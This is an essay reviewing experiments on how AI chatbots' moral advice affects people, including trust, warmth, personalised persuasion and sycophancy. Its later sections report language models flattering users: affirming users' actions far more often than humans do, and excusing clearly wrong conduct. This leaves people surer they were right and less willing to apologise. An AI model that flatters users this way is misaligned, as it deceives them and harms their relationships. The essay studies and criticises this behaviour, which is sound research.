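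There is little evidence that AI can persuade people to give up money because it is the right thing to do. Paying participants makes an experiment a demanding test only when the advice goes against their interests, and people who follow advice to lie about a die roll earn more. Advice to be honest had no detectable effect on die reports. Cooperation rose to 90% when players knew the chatbot favoured it, but they also had reason to expect cooperation in return. The best evidence in favour is Babin and Chauhan's finding that AI advice increased prosocial behaviour in games with a dollar at stake.

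The office worker has much more to lose. Reporting her colleague could end a friendship, and keeping quiet could put her own job at risk. None of these experiments shows how AI advice affects people when they could lose that much by following it.

### Following advice at home

The largest study of advice in daily life has no such artificial task, but it relies on participants' own reports of what they did. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, randomly assigned 2,302 UK adults to a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a personal problem with their health, work or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies and interests. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

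Among people who had discussed a personal problem with a chatbot, 75.6% said they had followed its advice, as did 59.5% of those who had chatted about their hobbies. Many people evidently say they followed a chatbot's advice even when they didn't come to it with a problem, so the 75.6% figure alone is not strong evidence of influence.

People who follow a chatbot's advice might have done the same thing without it. Suppose a chatbot advises 100 people to have an honest talk with a sister they have quarrelled with, and 70 do so. If 60 of those 70 would have done it anyway, the advice changed what ten people did. To measure this effect, researchers could randomly give people with similar problems different recommendations, then ask everyone whether they took each of the recommended actions, including those the chatbot suggested only to others.

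The study gives firmer evidence about personalisation because the researchers varied it at random. When the chatbot had access to people's personal details and their answers about the problem, 77.7% said they had followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it did not. The difference is real but small, and it could arise because the personalised advice was better, more persuasive or both.

Even among people who described the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed the advice. The rate was also above 60% for high-stakes advice, which an AI grader identified by how consequential, time-consuming and hard to reverse the suggested action was. The participants were volunteers in a study that used a filter to block harmful replies, so the results may not apply to people who turn to a chatbot in a crisis.

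Luettgau and colleagues detected no lasting benefit from following the advice. People who had discussed a problem felt somewhat worse straight after the conversation than those who had talked about hobbies, and two to three weeks later the groups' well-being did not differ. The study did not separate moral problems from other personal ones, and well-being would be a poor test of moral advice in any case, because reporting a friend may be the right thing to do and still leave the office worker miserable for months.

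## Do people follow AI moral advice because they trust the adviser?

Trust seems to matter less than we might expect once people have read the advice. People usually rate AI advisers as less trustworthy than human ones, but advice from either tends to change their judgements by a similar amount. In one experiment, a chatbot that had just given people ridiculous answers influenced them as much as a sensible one. Trust probably matters more when people decide whether to ask a chatbot at all.

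Trust means willingness to rely on an adviser. Researchers measure it with ratings, and measure influence by checking whether people's judgements or choices change. According to *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (2026), computer scientists try to build AI that people will trust because they hope this will lead more people to use it. But in two survey studies reported in *Dissociated Responses to AI* (Aydin and Malle, 2024), advice from an AI persuaded people as strongly as advice from a human, even though people consistently trusted the AI less and approved of it less. Aydin and Malle suggest that people assess the content of advice separately from its source.

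### The chatbot that recommended interpretive dance

In their second study, Landes and colleagues deliberately made some people distrust a chatbot before it gave them moral advice. They analysed answers from 490 people in the UK, who judged the laptop or used-car dilemma before and after trying AdviceAI, the same chatbot as in the third study.

The researchers had instructed the chatbot to be very useful to half of them and to give the rest advice that "looks useful but is actually not useful at all". When one participant asked what to do about teammates who weren't doing their share, the version told to be useless recommended daily interpretive dance sessions and at least three varieties of potted plant. The useful version told someone with a similar problem to ask for a private meeting with the manager and bring specific examples of their own work.

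After asking it two questions of their own, participants rated the quality of the chatbot's advice on a scale from −50 to 50. The useful version averaged 38 and the absurd one −33. Everyone then saw the laptop or used-car dilemma again, with sensible advice that GPT-4o had written for the researchers' first study. Some read advice to take the selfish option and others advice to take the generous one. The regression results imply these average changes on a 100-point slider:

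| Chatbot's earlier advice | After selfish advice | After generous advice |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | 18 points more selfish | 6 points more generous |
| Absurd | 18 points more selfish | 11 points more generous |

The absurd chatbot had at least as much influence as the useful one. Selfish and generous advice moved people about 24 points apart when it came from the useful chatbot and 29 points apart when it came from the absurd one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The absurd answers could still have reduced the chatbot's influence, but by about a fifth at most.

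After the final advice, people still rated the useful chatbot as much more trustworthy than the absurd one and said they would be much more willing to follow its advice (*d* of about 1.1 for each). From these ratings, we would have expected the absurd chatbot to have far less influence than it did.

Trust ratings also did not match the effect of the advice. Participants trusted the chatbot more when it gave generous advice, but selfish advice changed their answers more, by an average of 22 points compared with 15, counting movement in either direction. As in the paid games, this may simply be because people's first answers tend to be generous, which leaves more room to move towards selfishness.

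Landes and colleagues report that answers changed by 18.5 points on average, but this includes people who moved away from the advice. The average movement towards it was about 13 points. They also chose these two dilemmas because AI advice about them had clearly made a difference in their first study, so the effect on other everyday dilemmas is probably smaller. Neither problem should bias the comparison between the two chatbots.

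It is less certain that people were following an adviser they distrusted. The final advice was sensible, and people who had used the absurd chatbot evidently noticed, because their average rating of its quality rose from −33 to about 1. They may have decided it was better at moral questions than at office politics. But they still rated it well below the useful chatbot, whose average rating was 31 by then.

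In the next study, absurdity did matter when it was part of the recommendation itself, as people moved away from a recommendation that mentioned sentient laptops. So people seem to judge each piece of advice as they read it and pay little attention to the adviser's record. If the office worker's chatbot gave her a hopeless recipe yesterday, she might think less of it today but still be influenced by a reasonable-sounding reply about the expenses.

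### Advice from convicted criminals

People can also distrust an adviser because of where its opinions come from. In *Zombies in the Loop?*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2022) gave participants different accounts of how an algorithm had formed its moral views. They ran three experiments in March 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and analysed answers from 1,593 Americans.

Participants imagined having to choose between a friend and a stranger. Some imagined being recruiters who thought the stranger was the better candidate for a job but felt obliged to the friend. Others had to decide whose firm to raid for suspected money laundering, or who should get the next place on a waiting list for a kidney. An adviser told them that favouring the friend was either ethically acceptable or unacceptable. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they leaned towards favouring the stranger. The table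 shows how much their ratings differed depending on the advice.

| Adviser | Effect of the advice |
|---|---|
| Impartial human | 16 points |
| Algorithm based on the judgements of impartial humans | 13 points |
| Algorithm whose basis nobody knew | 11 points |
| Convicted criminal | None detected |
| Algorithm based on the judgements of convicted criminals | Clear effect |

Advice from the algorithm based on impartial humans raised the share of decisions for the friend from 20% to 34%, if we count any answer below 50 as such a decision. Not telling people what an algorithm was based on made no detectable difference to its influence, but the samples were too small to rule out a difference of about ten points. More surprisingly, people ignored a convict's advice but not the advice of an algorithm that imitated convicts.

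Krügel and colleagues conclude that people trust AI too much, but they inferred this trust from the fact that people followed the advice. Participants might have given the algorithm a very low rating and been influenced anyway, as happened in the interpretive-dance study. The experiments are therefore better evidence that untrustworthy advisers can influence people than that people trust them.

The comparison between the convict and the algorithm is also weaker than it looks, because the researchers didn't randomly assign participants to the two advisers. They tested the algorithm first and recruited people for the convict's advice afterwards, so the two groups may have differed in ways that affected their answers.

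It can also be sensible to treat the two advisers differently. Someone might suspect an individual criminal of a personal motive but think a pattern drawn from many people's judgements is more reliable. And as Krügel and colleagues acknowledge, a person who has broken the law may still know what is right. A participant who believed this had no strong reason to reject the algorithm.

The researchers suggest that people assumed the algorithm was sound because they wanted an easy way out of the dilemma. This can be only part of the explanation, because people disregarded a convict's advice, which would have been just as convenient. People may find it easier to assume the best of an algorithm than of someone they know has a criminal record.

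### GPT-4 against a newspaper's ethicist

Some distrust of AI advice comes from people who have never read any. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) examined how people respond when they read it. The study used 20 dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' questions. All 20 had appeared after GPT-4's release, so the model was unlikely to have seen Appiah's answers in training. The researchers gave GPT-4 one of his other replies as an example of his style and had it answer the same questions.

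In a pilot study, 187 people judged the replies without knowing who had written them. They included online participants, MBA students and a panel of clergy and academics with expertise in ethics. Those who rated replies one at a time found GPT-4's and Appiah's about equally useful, with a difference of 0.11 points on a seven-point scale. Those who had to choose between the two preferred GPT-4's 57% of the time.

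That preference was slight, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 64%. The preference came mainly from the online participants, who chose GPT-4's advice in about 60% of cases. The experts chose it in 55.5% of cases, but only 11 of them made the comparison, so the result doesn't show that experts prefer GPT-4's advice.

Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) found a stronger result in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*. As Meincke and colleagues describe it, people rated GPT-4o's moral advice above that of ordinary Americans and of Appiah on qualities such as trustworthiness and correctness. Meincke and colleagues point out that some of the columns in that study were published before GPT-4o's training cutoff. The model might therefore have learned from the answers its advice was compared with.

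In their main experiment, Meincke and colleagues randomly assigned 642 people to three groups. Each person considered five of the dilemmas.

| What people saw | What they chose | Share choosing the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The dilemma only | The adviser they would prefer to hear from | 27% |
| Both replies, with their sources | The more useful reply | 47% |
| Both replies, without their sources | The more useful reply | 54% |

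The researchers interpret the rise from 27% to 47% as a sign that people become less averse to AI advice once they see how good it is. That may be part of the explanation, but the researchers acknowledge that the two groups answered different questions. The office worker could find a chatbot's reply more useful than a columnist's and still prefer to take her problem to a person. She might want to be understood, or to talk to someone who has lost a friend over something similar.

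The last two groups answered the same question about the same replies, so the difference between them is a cleaner measure of algorithm aversion. Revealing the source lowered the AI's share by about seven percentage points. People who knew the sources also rated Appiah's replies 0.28 points higher than GPT-4's on a seven-point scale, while those who didn't know rated them about equally.

In four of the 20 dilemmas, people who had read both replies chose the AI less often than people who had read neither. These dilemmas were less emotional than the rest. One was about moving beach gear that somebody had left unattended, and another was about paying to enter a Confederate historical site. Appiah had told the readers clearly what to do, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract. The researchers noticed this pattern only afterwards, but it suggests that people sometimes want a definite answer more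 than a thoughtful discussion.

Meincke and colleagues suggest that organisations could let people read AI advice before telling them where it came from, though they warn that this raises questions about manipulation. Their own results suggest there would be little to gain, since people chose the AI's reply nearly half the time even when they knew the source from the start.

None of these comparisons measured whether the advice changed people's minds. People can admire advice that confirms what they already thought. In the lottery study by Maier and colleagues, people rated ChatGPT as far more trustworthy than human advisers but did not donate more after talking to it.

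### Who treats AI as a moral authority?

People differ in how much moral authority they give to AI, and their reasons may have little to do with the quality of its advice. They may accept an AI's conclusions when these suit their existing beliefs. Liu and Moore (2025) tested this in three experiments with 804 people, reported in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions*. The AI in their stories was a program that looks for unusual patterns in decisions, not a chatbot.

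In one story, it found that a loan manager was unusually likely to reject mortgage applications from same-sex couples. In another, it found that a judge was unusually likely to rule against companies in pollution cases. Liu and Moore expected liberals to be more troubled by the loan manager and conservatives by the judge.

In the third experiment, 302 people said whether the accused person should be suspended during an investigation, and whether they trusted the AI's judgement. Stronger supporters of LGBTQ+ rights were more willing to suspend someone the AI had flagged for discriminating against gay people, but not someone it had flagged for favouring gay people. In the stories about pollution, people's attitudes to the environment made a similar difference to their willingness to act.

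People may still have been judging the AI reasonably. Someone who thinks that courts are too lenient with polluters may accept that the program counted the judge's rulings correctly but not object to those rulings. Trust ratings are more informative here, because people were asked about the AI's judgement. In the stories about LGBTQ+ rights, these ratings also depended on people's beliefs, though the effect was only just detectable. There was no clear effect of this kind in the stories about the environment.

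People who were more positive about AI's usefulness trusted its judgement more, by about a quarter of a standard deviation for each standard deviation of positivity. But they were not detectably more willing to suspend the accused person. So someone can trust an AI's finding and still hesitate to act on it, perhaps because suspending a person based on a statistical pattern seems unfair.

However, people who gave a verdict a higher trust rating also tended to be more willing to act on it, with a correlation of 0.46. Trust could have made them more willing to act. But they answered both questions about the same story, so people who already thought the behaviour was wrong could equally have given higher answers to both.

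Religious belief is another possible influence. In the studies by Zheng and colleagues, more religious participants consulted chatbots about morality more often, apparently because they sought moral advice more often in general. Religious people might seem especially likely to reject moral advice from a machine, since the Vatican has warned against substituting technology for God, and a Catholic website removed its AI priest's clerical title within two days of launch after a public backlash.

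How often people consulted 13 other sources, none of them religious, explained about 70% of the association in the first study and 45% in the second. The belief that chatbots are trusted authorities on morality explained about another fifth in each study. Seeing chatbots as humanlike and respecting authority in general explained nothing further once the researchers accounted for the other factors.

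These percentages don't establish a cause, because Zheng and colleagues questioned each person only once. People may consult chatbots because they see them as authorities, or they may come to see them as authorities by consulting them. In the second study, the link between religious practice and perceived authority was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, income, social status and politics.

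The survey's response scale may also have strengthened the main association. People used the same scale, from "never" to "once a day or more", to report how often they prayed, asked friends and other sources for advice, and consulted chatbots. Anyone who tends to choose high numbers on such scales would appear more religious and more eager for advice of every kind. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't establish causes, so their evidence doesn't support the causal wording of their conclusion that religious people may be receptive to AI "not despite their religiosity, but because of it".

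### Trust before and after people read the advice

Trust predicts how people rate advice better than it predicts how much the advice influences them. A source label changed people's ratings of GPT-4's replies, and absurd answers ruined AdviceAI's reputation without detectably reducing its influence. People's answers to surveys about whether they would follow an AI may therefore not predict what they do after reading its advice. The same caution applies to evidence from healthcare, cited in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* (2026), that people are more willing to follow an artificial agent's ethical recommendations when it seems intelligent.

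Most experiments can't detect an effect of trust on whether people ask for advice, because the researchers give it to everyone. Outside the laboratory, people can decide not to ask. Research on algorithm aversion has often given people this choice. Krügel and colleagues explain that people who can choose between a human adviser and an algorithm tend to choose the human, and that they quickly lose confidence in an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Landes and colleagues' participants also saw many mistakes, but they couldn't stop using the chatbot.

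Trust could matter a great deal even if it made advice no more persuasive, because it could make people more likely to ask for advice. Suppose 60 out of 100 people who trust chatbots would ask one about a moral problem, compared with 20 out of 100 who distrust them. If the advice changes the minds of one in ten people who read it, it would change six minds in the trusting group and two in the distrustful group.

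The evidence on whom people ask for advice fits this idea but doesn't prove it. Before seeing any advice, Meincke and colleagues' participants favoured the AI in only 27% of choices. In both of Zheng and colleagues' studies, people who saw chatbots as moral authorities consulted them more often, even when the researchers accounted for how much advice they sought elsewhere. Myers and Everett found that people distrust utilitarian advisers, but this may reflect whom people would ask more than whose arguments would persuade them.

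Distrust can't protect people in this way when they encounter an AI's views without asking for them. Zheng and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI writing assistant shifted people's attitudes on social issues through how it completed their sentences. Someone who would never ask a chatbot for moral advice might still use one to help write an email about a colleague's expenses.

A small change to Landes and colleagues' design would test whether trust works mainly by affecting who asks the chatbot for advice. After using the sensible or the absurd chatbot, participants would choose to consult it about the laptop, ask a human adviser or decide alone. The researchers would then compare the final judgements of everyone in the two groups, including those who never asked. If trust matters mainly when people decide whether to ask, far fewer would consult the absurd chatbot, but its advice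 would influence those who did about as much as the sensible chatbot's advice would.

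## Do warmth and agreement give an AI adviser more influence?

Agreement seems to give an AI adviser more influence than warmth does. In experiments so far, a friendly manner has made little difference to what people decide. But people whose chatbot approves of how they behaved in a quarrel end up more confident that they were right, and less willing to apologise, than people whose chatbot disapproves.

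Warmth and agreement are different things, though both can create rapport, a user's sense of a warm or familiar relationship with the adviser. Suppose the office worker raised the expense claims in front of the whole team, and her colleague has stopped speaking to her. She asks a chatbot whether she handled it badly.

| | Approves | Disapproves |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | "Oh, that sounds so hard! You were honest, and that took courage." | "Oh, that sounds so hard! I do think he deserved a quiet word first, though." |
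| Neutral | "You were right to raise it openly." | "You should have spoken to him privately first." |

A study that compared only the warm, approving reply with the neutral, disapproving one could not tell which difference mattered.

### A friendly chat before the moral advice

Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Not warm or cold, but appropriate*, tested whether a chatbot's manner in an ordinary conversation affects how people see its moral advice afterwards. Dolan (2026) describes the experiment in *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence*. The 447 participants came from an online panel in China and were mostly young, urban and well educated. They first spent about six minutes in a 20-turn conversation with a chatbot about stress and how they coped with it. Some talked to a warm chatbot that expressed care and used emojis, while others talked to a formal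 one that focused on logic and efficiency.

Some participants then read a moral dilemma that involved harm but no risk of death, and others read one in which lives were at stake. The chatbot gave a prewritten recommendation either to accept harm to one person for a greater benefit or to refuse to cause harm.

The chatbot's manner had little effect by itself, because its effect depended on the case. When the stakes were low, people tended to trust the warm chatbot more and to see it as more capable of moral feeling. When lives were at stake, they saw the formal chatbot as having more moral feeling and more moral agency (the ability to make deliberate choices and answer for them), especially when it recommended a sacrifice.

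People also attributed slightly more moral emotion to the chatbot when it accepted the sacrifice than when it refused. This is surprising given Myers and Everett's finding that people distrust advisers who give utilitarian advice. Zhang suggests that participants saw the recommendation as a sign of concern for saving lives. Both results can be right, since someone may think an adviser cares about people and still not want its advice.

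These findings depend on combinations of manner, stakes and recommendation, and such patterns often fail to reappear in new samples. Each of the eight combinations had only about 56 people, if the groups were equal in size. The outcomes were also ratings of the chatbot, so they can't show whether its manner changed anyone's view of the dilemma. In other experiments, ratings of an adviser have predicted its influence poorly.

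*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of influence, although it was mainly about agreement. In the study, 804 Americans imagined that they had behaved questionably in a dispute, then read an AI's reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour, in either a warm, informal tone or a machine-like one. The tone had no detectable effect on how right people thought they had been or on their willingness to make amends.

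The tone did affect moral trust, or belief in the adviser's integrity. The regression results imply that approval raised moral trust by about 0.6 points on a scale from 0 to 7 when the tone was machine-like, but hardly at all when it was warm. This difference between the tones was only just statistically significant. If it is real, a friendly adviser can tell people they were wrong without seeming less moral.

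### Warmth and personal details in other decisions

Two other experiments from 2026 varied an AI's manner more carefully, but neither asked people a moral question. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) told 407 people in the UK about an invented city facing floods. In the scenario, experts had recommended setting money aside for the risks of a new flood barrier, leaving less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve the budget, discussed it with an AI that argued against the experts, and decided again.

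Every version of the AI used the same arguments. The warm version added greetings, emojis and praise such as "Great question". Another version explained the arguments with analogies from the participant's job, studies or hobbies, and a fourth version did both. The researchers measured persuasion by how much people's confidence in the experts fell on a 100-point scale.

| Version of the AI | Persuasion compared with the plain version |
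|---|---|
| Warm | 7 points less |
| Personal analogies | 7 points less |
| Both | About 4 points less, which could be chance |

Warmth seemed to make the AI less persuasive, though the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 14 points. Perhaps this was because emojis look out of place in a discussion of flood risk. That would fit Zhang and Zhao's results, but the researchers did not test it. The plain AI may also have been friendly enough already, since people rated it above the midpoint for warmth.

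None of this detectably affected people's decisions. Of those who had first approved the budget, between 54% and 60% rejected it after talking to the AI, whichever version they used. Neither warmth nor personal analogies detectably changed people's trust.

In the other experiment, *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people to rank shares in three companies as long-term investments. An AI then argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance, and participants ranked the shares again. The AI matched its style to some participants' personalities, for example by using exclamation marks and emojis with extraverts. It connected its arguments to some participants' circumstances and values, such as their income, their household or a preference for things that last.

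Matching people's style had no reliable effect on their rankings, but referring to their circumstances and values did. Of the people whose circumstances and values the AI referred to, 59% changed their ranking, compared with 35% of the others. The first group also moved closer to the AI's ranking and felt that the AI had influenced them more. But they did not rate it as more trustworthy or likeable, so rapport is an unlikely explanation.

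Personal details thus weakened persuasion in one experiment and strengthened it in the other, perhaps because only some of them were relevant to the decision. A gardening analogy doesn't help anyone judge whether a flood budget is too large, but a person's income and plans affect which investments suit her. If moral advice works the same way, the office worker's chatbot would gain little influence by comparing her team to an orchestra because she plays the violin. It might gain more by mentioning that her colleague covered her shifts when her father was ill.

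All these conversations were short, and rapport between people usually takes much longer to develop. Companion chatbots, which companies design for continuing friendship or romance, would be the obvious place to study it, but no one seems to have followed their users over time to see whether the chatbots' moral advice becomes more influential as the relationship grows. *Who's in Charge?* included very long conversations but had no comparison group, so it can't be used to tell whether this happens either.

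Outside experiments, warmer AI systems may also agree with users more. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* (2026) cites research in which tuning language models to be warm and empathetic also made them more sycophantic. A companion chatbot could therefore influence people through its agreement even if its tone made no difference.

### How often models take the user's side

Cheng began studying sycophancy, or undue agreement with users, after learning that undergraduates were using AI to draft breakup texts, according to Stanford University (2026). Earlier research had mostly tested whether models agree with false statements of fact, whereas Cheng and colleagues examined whether models affirm people's actions.

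Researchers gave three kinds of material to 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and several from Meta's Llama family. Another model then judged whether each reply affirmed the user's action.

| Material | Humans affirmed | AI affirmed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3,027 requests for advice | 39% | About 87% |
| 2,000 Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong | 0% | 51% |
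| 6,560 statements about possibly harmful acts, such as forging a signature | Not compared | 47% |

The paper reports that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". Lee (2026) points out in the Korean article *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* that this must mean percentage points, since the models affirmed people more than twice as often as humans did. The most agreeable, a Llama model, affirmed them 94% of the time.

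In one of the cases, reported by The Decoder, somebody had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked if that was wrong. The most popular human reply explained that visitors to parks without bins are expected to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and described the lack of bins as unfortunate.

The researchers calculated the 87% figure from only the replies that clearly approved or disapproved, which for a typical model were 885 of the 3,027. The rest were neutral, irrelevant or approved only by implication. An earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that when the researchers counted these other replies in various ways, models still affirmed people much more often than humans did.

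The 51% figure is harder to interpret. According to the earlier version, the models had to choose one of two verdicts on each Reddit post, so a model answering at random would also have cleared about half the posters. To show that a model favours the user, we would also need to know how often it finds posters at fault when the community had cleared them. But the models van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested found the narrator at fault far less often in free replies than when they had to give a verdict, so users who describe a quarrel without asking for a verdict may get even less criticism.

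### Are humans just as agreeable?

Much of the human advice in this comparison came from popular Reddit comments and the rest from professional columnists, neither of whom have to face the person they are criticising. Meng (2026) raised this objection in a letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Its main point, as quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), is that highly rated comments may not resemble real social interactions, in which people also flatter each other.

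In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues replied that the right comparison depends on what people expect from a chatbot. Many users treat chatbots as neutral outsiders, so the researchers compared them with people who had no stake in the quarrel. They found similar results when they replaced the Reddit verdicts with judgements from paid online workers. They accept that nobody yet knows how the models would compare with the user's own friends.

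In the donation chats run by Maier and colleagues, the AI affirmed people's plans much more often than human advisers with similar instructions did (87% against 47%). Reddit's bluntness can't explain that gap, because these advisers were talking live to the person they advised and no readers had voted for their replies. But they were still strangers, and a friend of the office worker might tell her as readily as a chatbot would that she did nothing wrong.

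### What approval does to people in a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from Reddit. Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all four, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Participants read either an approving reply or a disapproving one that followed the Reddit users' argument, and wrote a message to the other person in the dispute.

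In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own, such as a time when they had left somebody out or interfered in someone else's business, and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight turns. The researchers had told the model to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

Everyone rated how right they had been, from 1 to 7. They also rated whether they should apologise, do something to make things better and change something about themselves. The researchers combined the last three ratings into a measure of willingness to repair the relationship. The table shows how people who received approval differed from those who received disapproval.

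| Experiment | Felt right | Willing to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone varied | 2.04 points higher (62%) | 1.45 points lower (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, named source varied | 1.53 points higher (43%) | 1.03 points lower (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 1.04 points higher (25%) | 0.49 points lower (10%) |

The percentages compare average ratings, so the 28% doesn't mean that 28% fewer people would apologise. In the live chat, average willingness to repair was about 4.4 after approval and 4.9 after disapproval, so both groups were more willing than not. The messages people wrote are a more concrete measure. Of those who had read disapproval, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read approval.

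Participants in the imagined disputes had no history with the other person and could easily take their opinion from the only reply they read. Some may also have given the answer that seemed to be expected of them, given the reply. The live chat is closer to ordinary use because people knew the other person and had probably already formed a view. Its smaller effects are therefore a better guide to how approval would affect the office worker.

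People preferred the approving AI even though it made them less willing to make amends. They rated the quality of its replies 9% to 15% higher, trusted it more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again for similar questions. In the second experiment, participants thought better of replies labelled as coming from a human, but the label did not detectably change their judgements about the dispute.

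Many people described the approving AI as "objective" or "fair". Approval also had a stronger effect on those who rated their adviser as more objective. But people may call an adviser objective after accepting its verdict, so this doesn't establish that seeming objective gave the adviser more influence.

It is unclear how well users recognise sycophancy. *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy* cites research suggesting that they seldom do. Yet participants in Maier and colleagues' study rated the AI's advice as more reassuring and closer to their first opinion than human advice (*d* = 0.63). Perhaps people notice that a chatbot agrees with them but don't suspect that it would have agreed with almost any opinion.

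### Approval compared with what?

The experiments didn't include a group that received a neutral reply or no reply, so they can't show how much of the gap came from approval and how much from disapproval. The whole gap may have come from disapproval making people more willing to apologise.

Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and explain that a neutral comparison is hard to create because people often took neutral replies as implicit approval. But the limitation means that the paper's title, which states that sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions, is stronger than the evidence.

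Later research suggests that much of the difference between the effects of approving and disapproving AIs may have come from the disapproval. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic AI with one that presented several perspectives without taking a side. In one study, 1,099 people had a single conversation about a conflict. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who talked to the neutral AI. This doesn't contradict the earlier results, which measured whether people felt they were right and were willing to apologise.

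In *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, Lee (2026) describes an experiment by Hall and Hart that supports the same conclusion. In the experiment, 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that agreed with them, one that challenged them or an ordinary one with no special instructions. People liked the agreeing chatbot more and wanted to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more and wrote longer, more developed replies. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the agreeing one.

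So the main effect of sycophancy on users of ordinary chatbots may be that they don't hear criticism. The office worker might have apologised to her colleague if someone had told her that she should have spoken to him privately first.

### The other person's side

Cheng and colleagues suggest a reason why approval and disapproval have such different effects. The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective, and earlier psychological research found that people who are focused on themselves are less inclined to make amends.

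In the office worker's case, an approving chatbot would write about her honesty and how uncomfortable the false claims had made her. A critical one would have to explain what she did wrong, which would be hard to do without mentioning that her colleague heard the accusation in front of people he works with every day. Picturing that may make an apology seem more necessary to her.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is exploratory. The researchers varied only whether the AI approved, but the replies also differed in other ways, including their verdict. The verdict could have changed people's minds even if the missing perspective had no effect. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that sycophantic AI did not reduce perspective-taking compared with neutral AI, which is another reason for caution.

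Researchers could test the explanation by comparing replies that are equally approving but differ in whether they mention the other person's side. One reply would mention only the office worker's feelings, and another would add: "He was probably humiliated, but you were still right to raise it." If the added sentence made people more willing to apologise, leaving out the other person's side would be part of the problem. A chatbot could then reduce the harm without telling users that they were wrong.

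### Agreement over several weeks

In the longest experiment on sycophantic advice, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic AI, a neutral AI, a challenging AI or no AI for three weeks. Those with an AI talked to it every other day about topics like relationships, careers and personal habits. All three AIs had the same instructions about tone, so the study separated the effect of agreement from that of warmth.

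People felt more understood by the sycophantic AI than by the neutral one from the start, and this feeling grew over the three weeks even though the AI kept no memory of earlier conversations. They also said they were more likely to act on its advice. They were more certain of their own views than people who used the challenging AI, but no more certain than people who used the neutral one, which again suggests that the difference came from the challenge rather than the agreement.

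| Measure | Sycophantic AI compared with neutral AI |
|---|---|
| Preference for asking close friends and family over the AI | Smaller by 0.37 points out of 7 |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 |
| Time spent with other people | No detectable difference |
| Intellectual humility, or openness to being wrong | No detectable difference |

The first two effects are small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, but they could matter for moral advice. Friends and relatives can correct a chatbot's flattery, since they may know the colleague or remember that the woman asking for advice has embarrassed people before. If the chatbot's agreement makes her more willing to ask it instead, she will hear those corrections less often.

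A shorter study in the same paper suggests how this might begin. After one conversation about a personal problem, 592 people thought about discussing it with someone close to them. Those who had talked to the sycophantic AI expected it to take more effort to make this person understand them (*d* = 0.18) and were more inclined to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough (*d* = 0.26).

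When another 500 participants tried all three versions without labels, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging AI more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

None of these studies followed people's moral judgements over time. The three-week experiment measured how people felt about their relationships and where they would go for advice, but not whether they became more certain they were right in their quarrels or less likely to apologise. Three weeks is also short compared with the months or years that some people spend using a chatbot.

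### Becoming surer without learning anything

Sycophantic advice differs from the advice in most experiments because the user supplies the verdict. The office worker tells the chatbot that she was only being honest, and it replies that honesty matters. She learns no new fact or principle, but the reply looks like a second opinion even though it repeats her own. In a study by Ibrahim and colleagues with 391 people, the sycophantic AI gave more emotional support and more certainty about what to do next than the neutral one, but it did not offer more practical advice or more new perspectives.

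How much should approval reassure her? That depends on how often the adviser approves of people who behaved badly. Suppose she begins by thinking it equally likely that she acted well or badly, and consults one of two invented advisers:

| Adviser | Approves if she acted well | Approves if she acted badly | How sure she should be after approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid friend | 80% | 30% | 73% |
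| Sycophantic chatbot | 95% | 80% | 54% |

The last column is the first percentage divided by the sum of the two. For the chatbot, this is 95 / (95 + 80), or 54%. Its approval tells her little because she would probably have received it even if she had acted badly. If she thinks the chatbot is as candid as her friend, she will be 73% sure that she acted well, when only 54% is justified. Disapproval from the chatbot would be far more informative. It happens in 5% of cases where she acted well and 20% where she acted badly, so if it disapproves, she should be 20% sure that she acted well.

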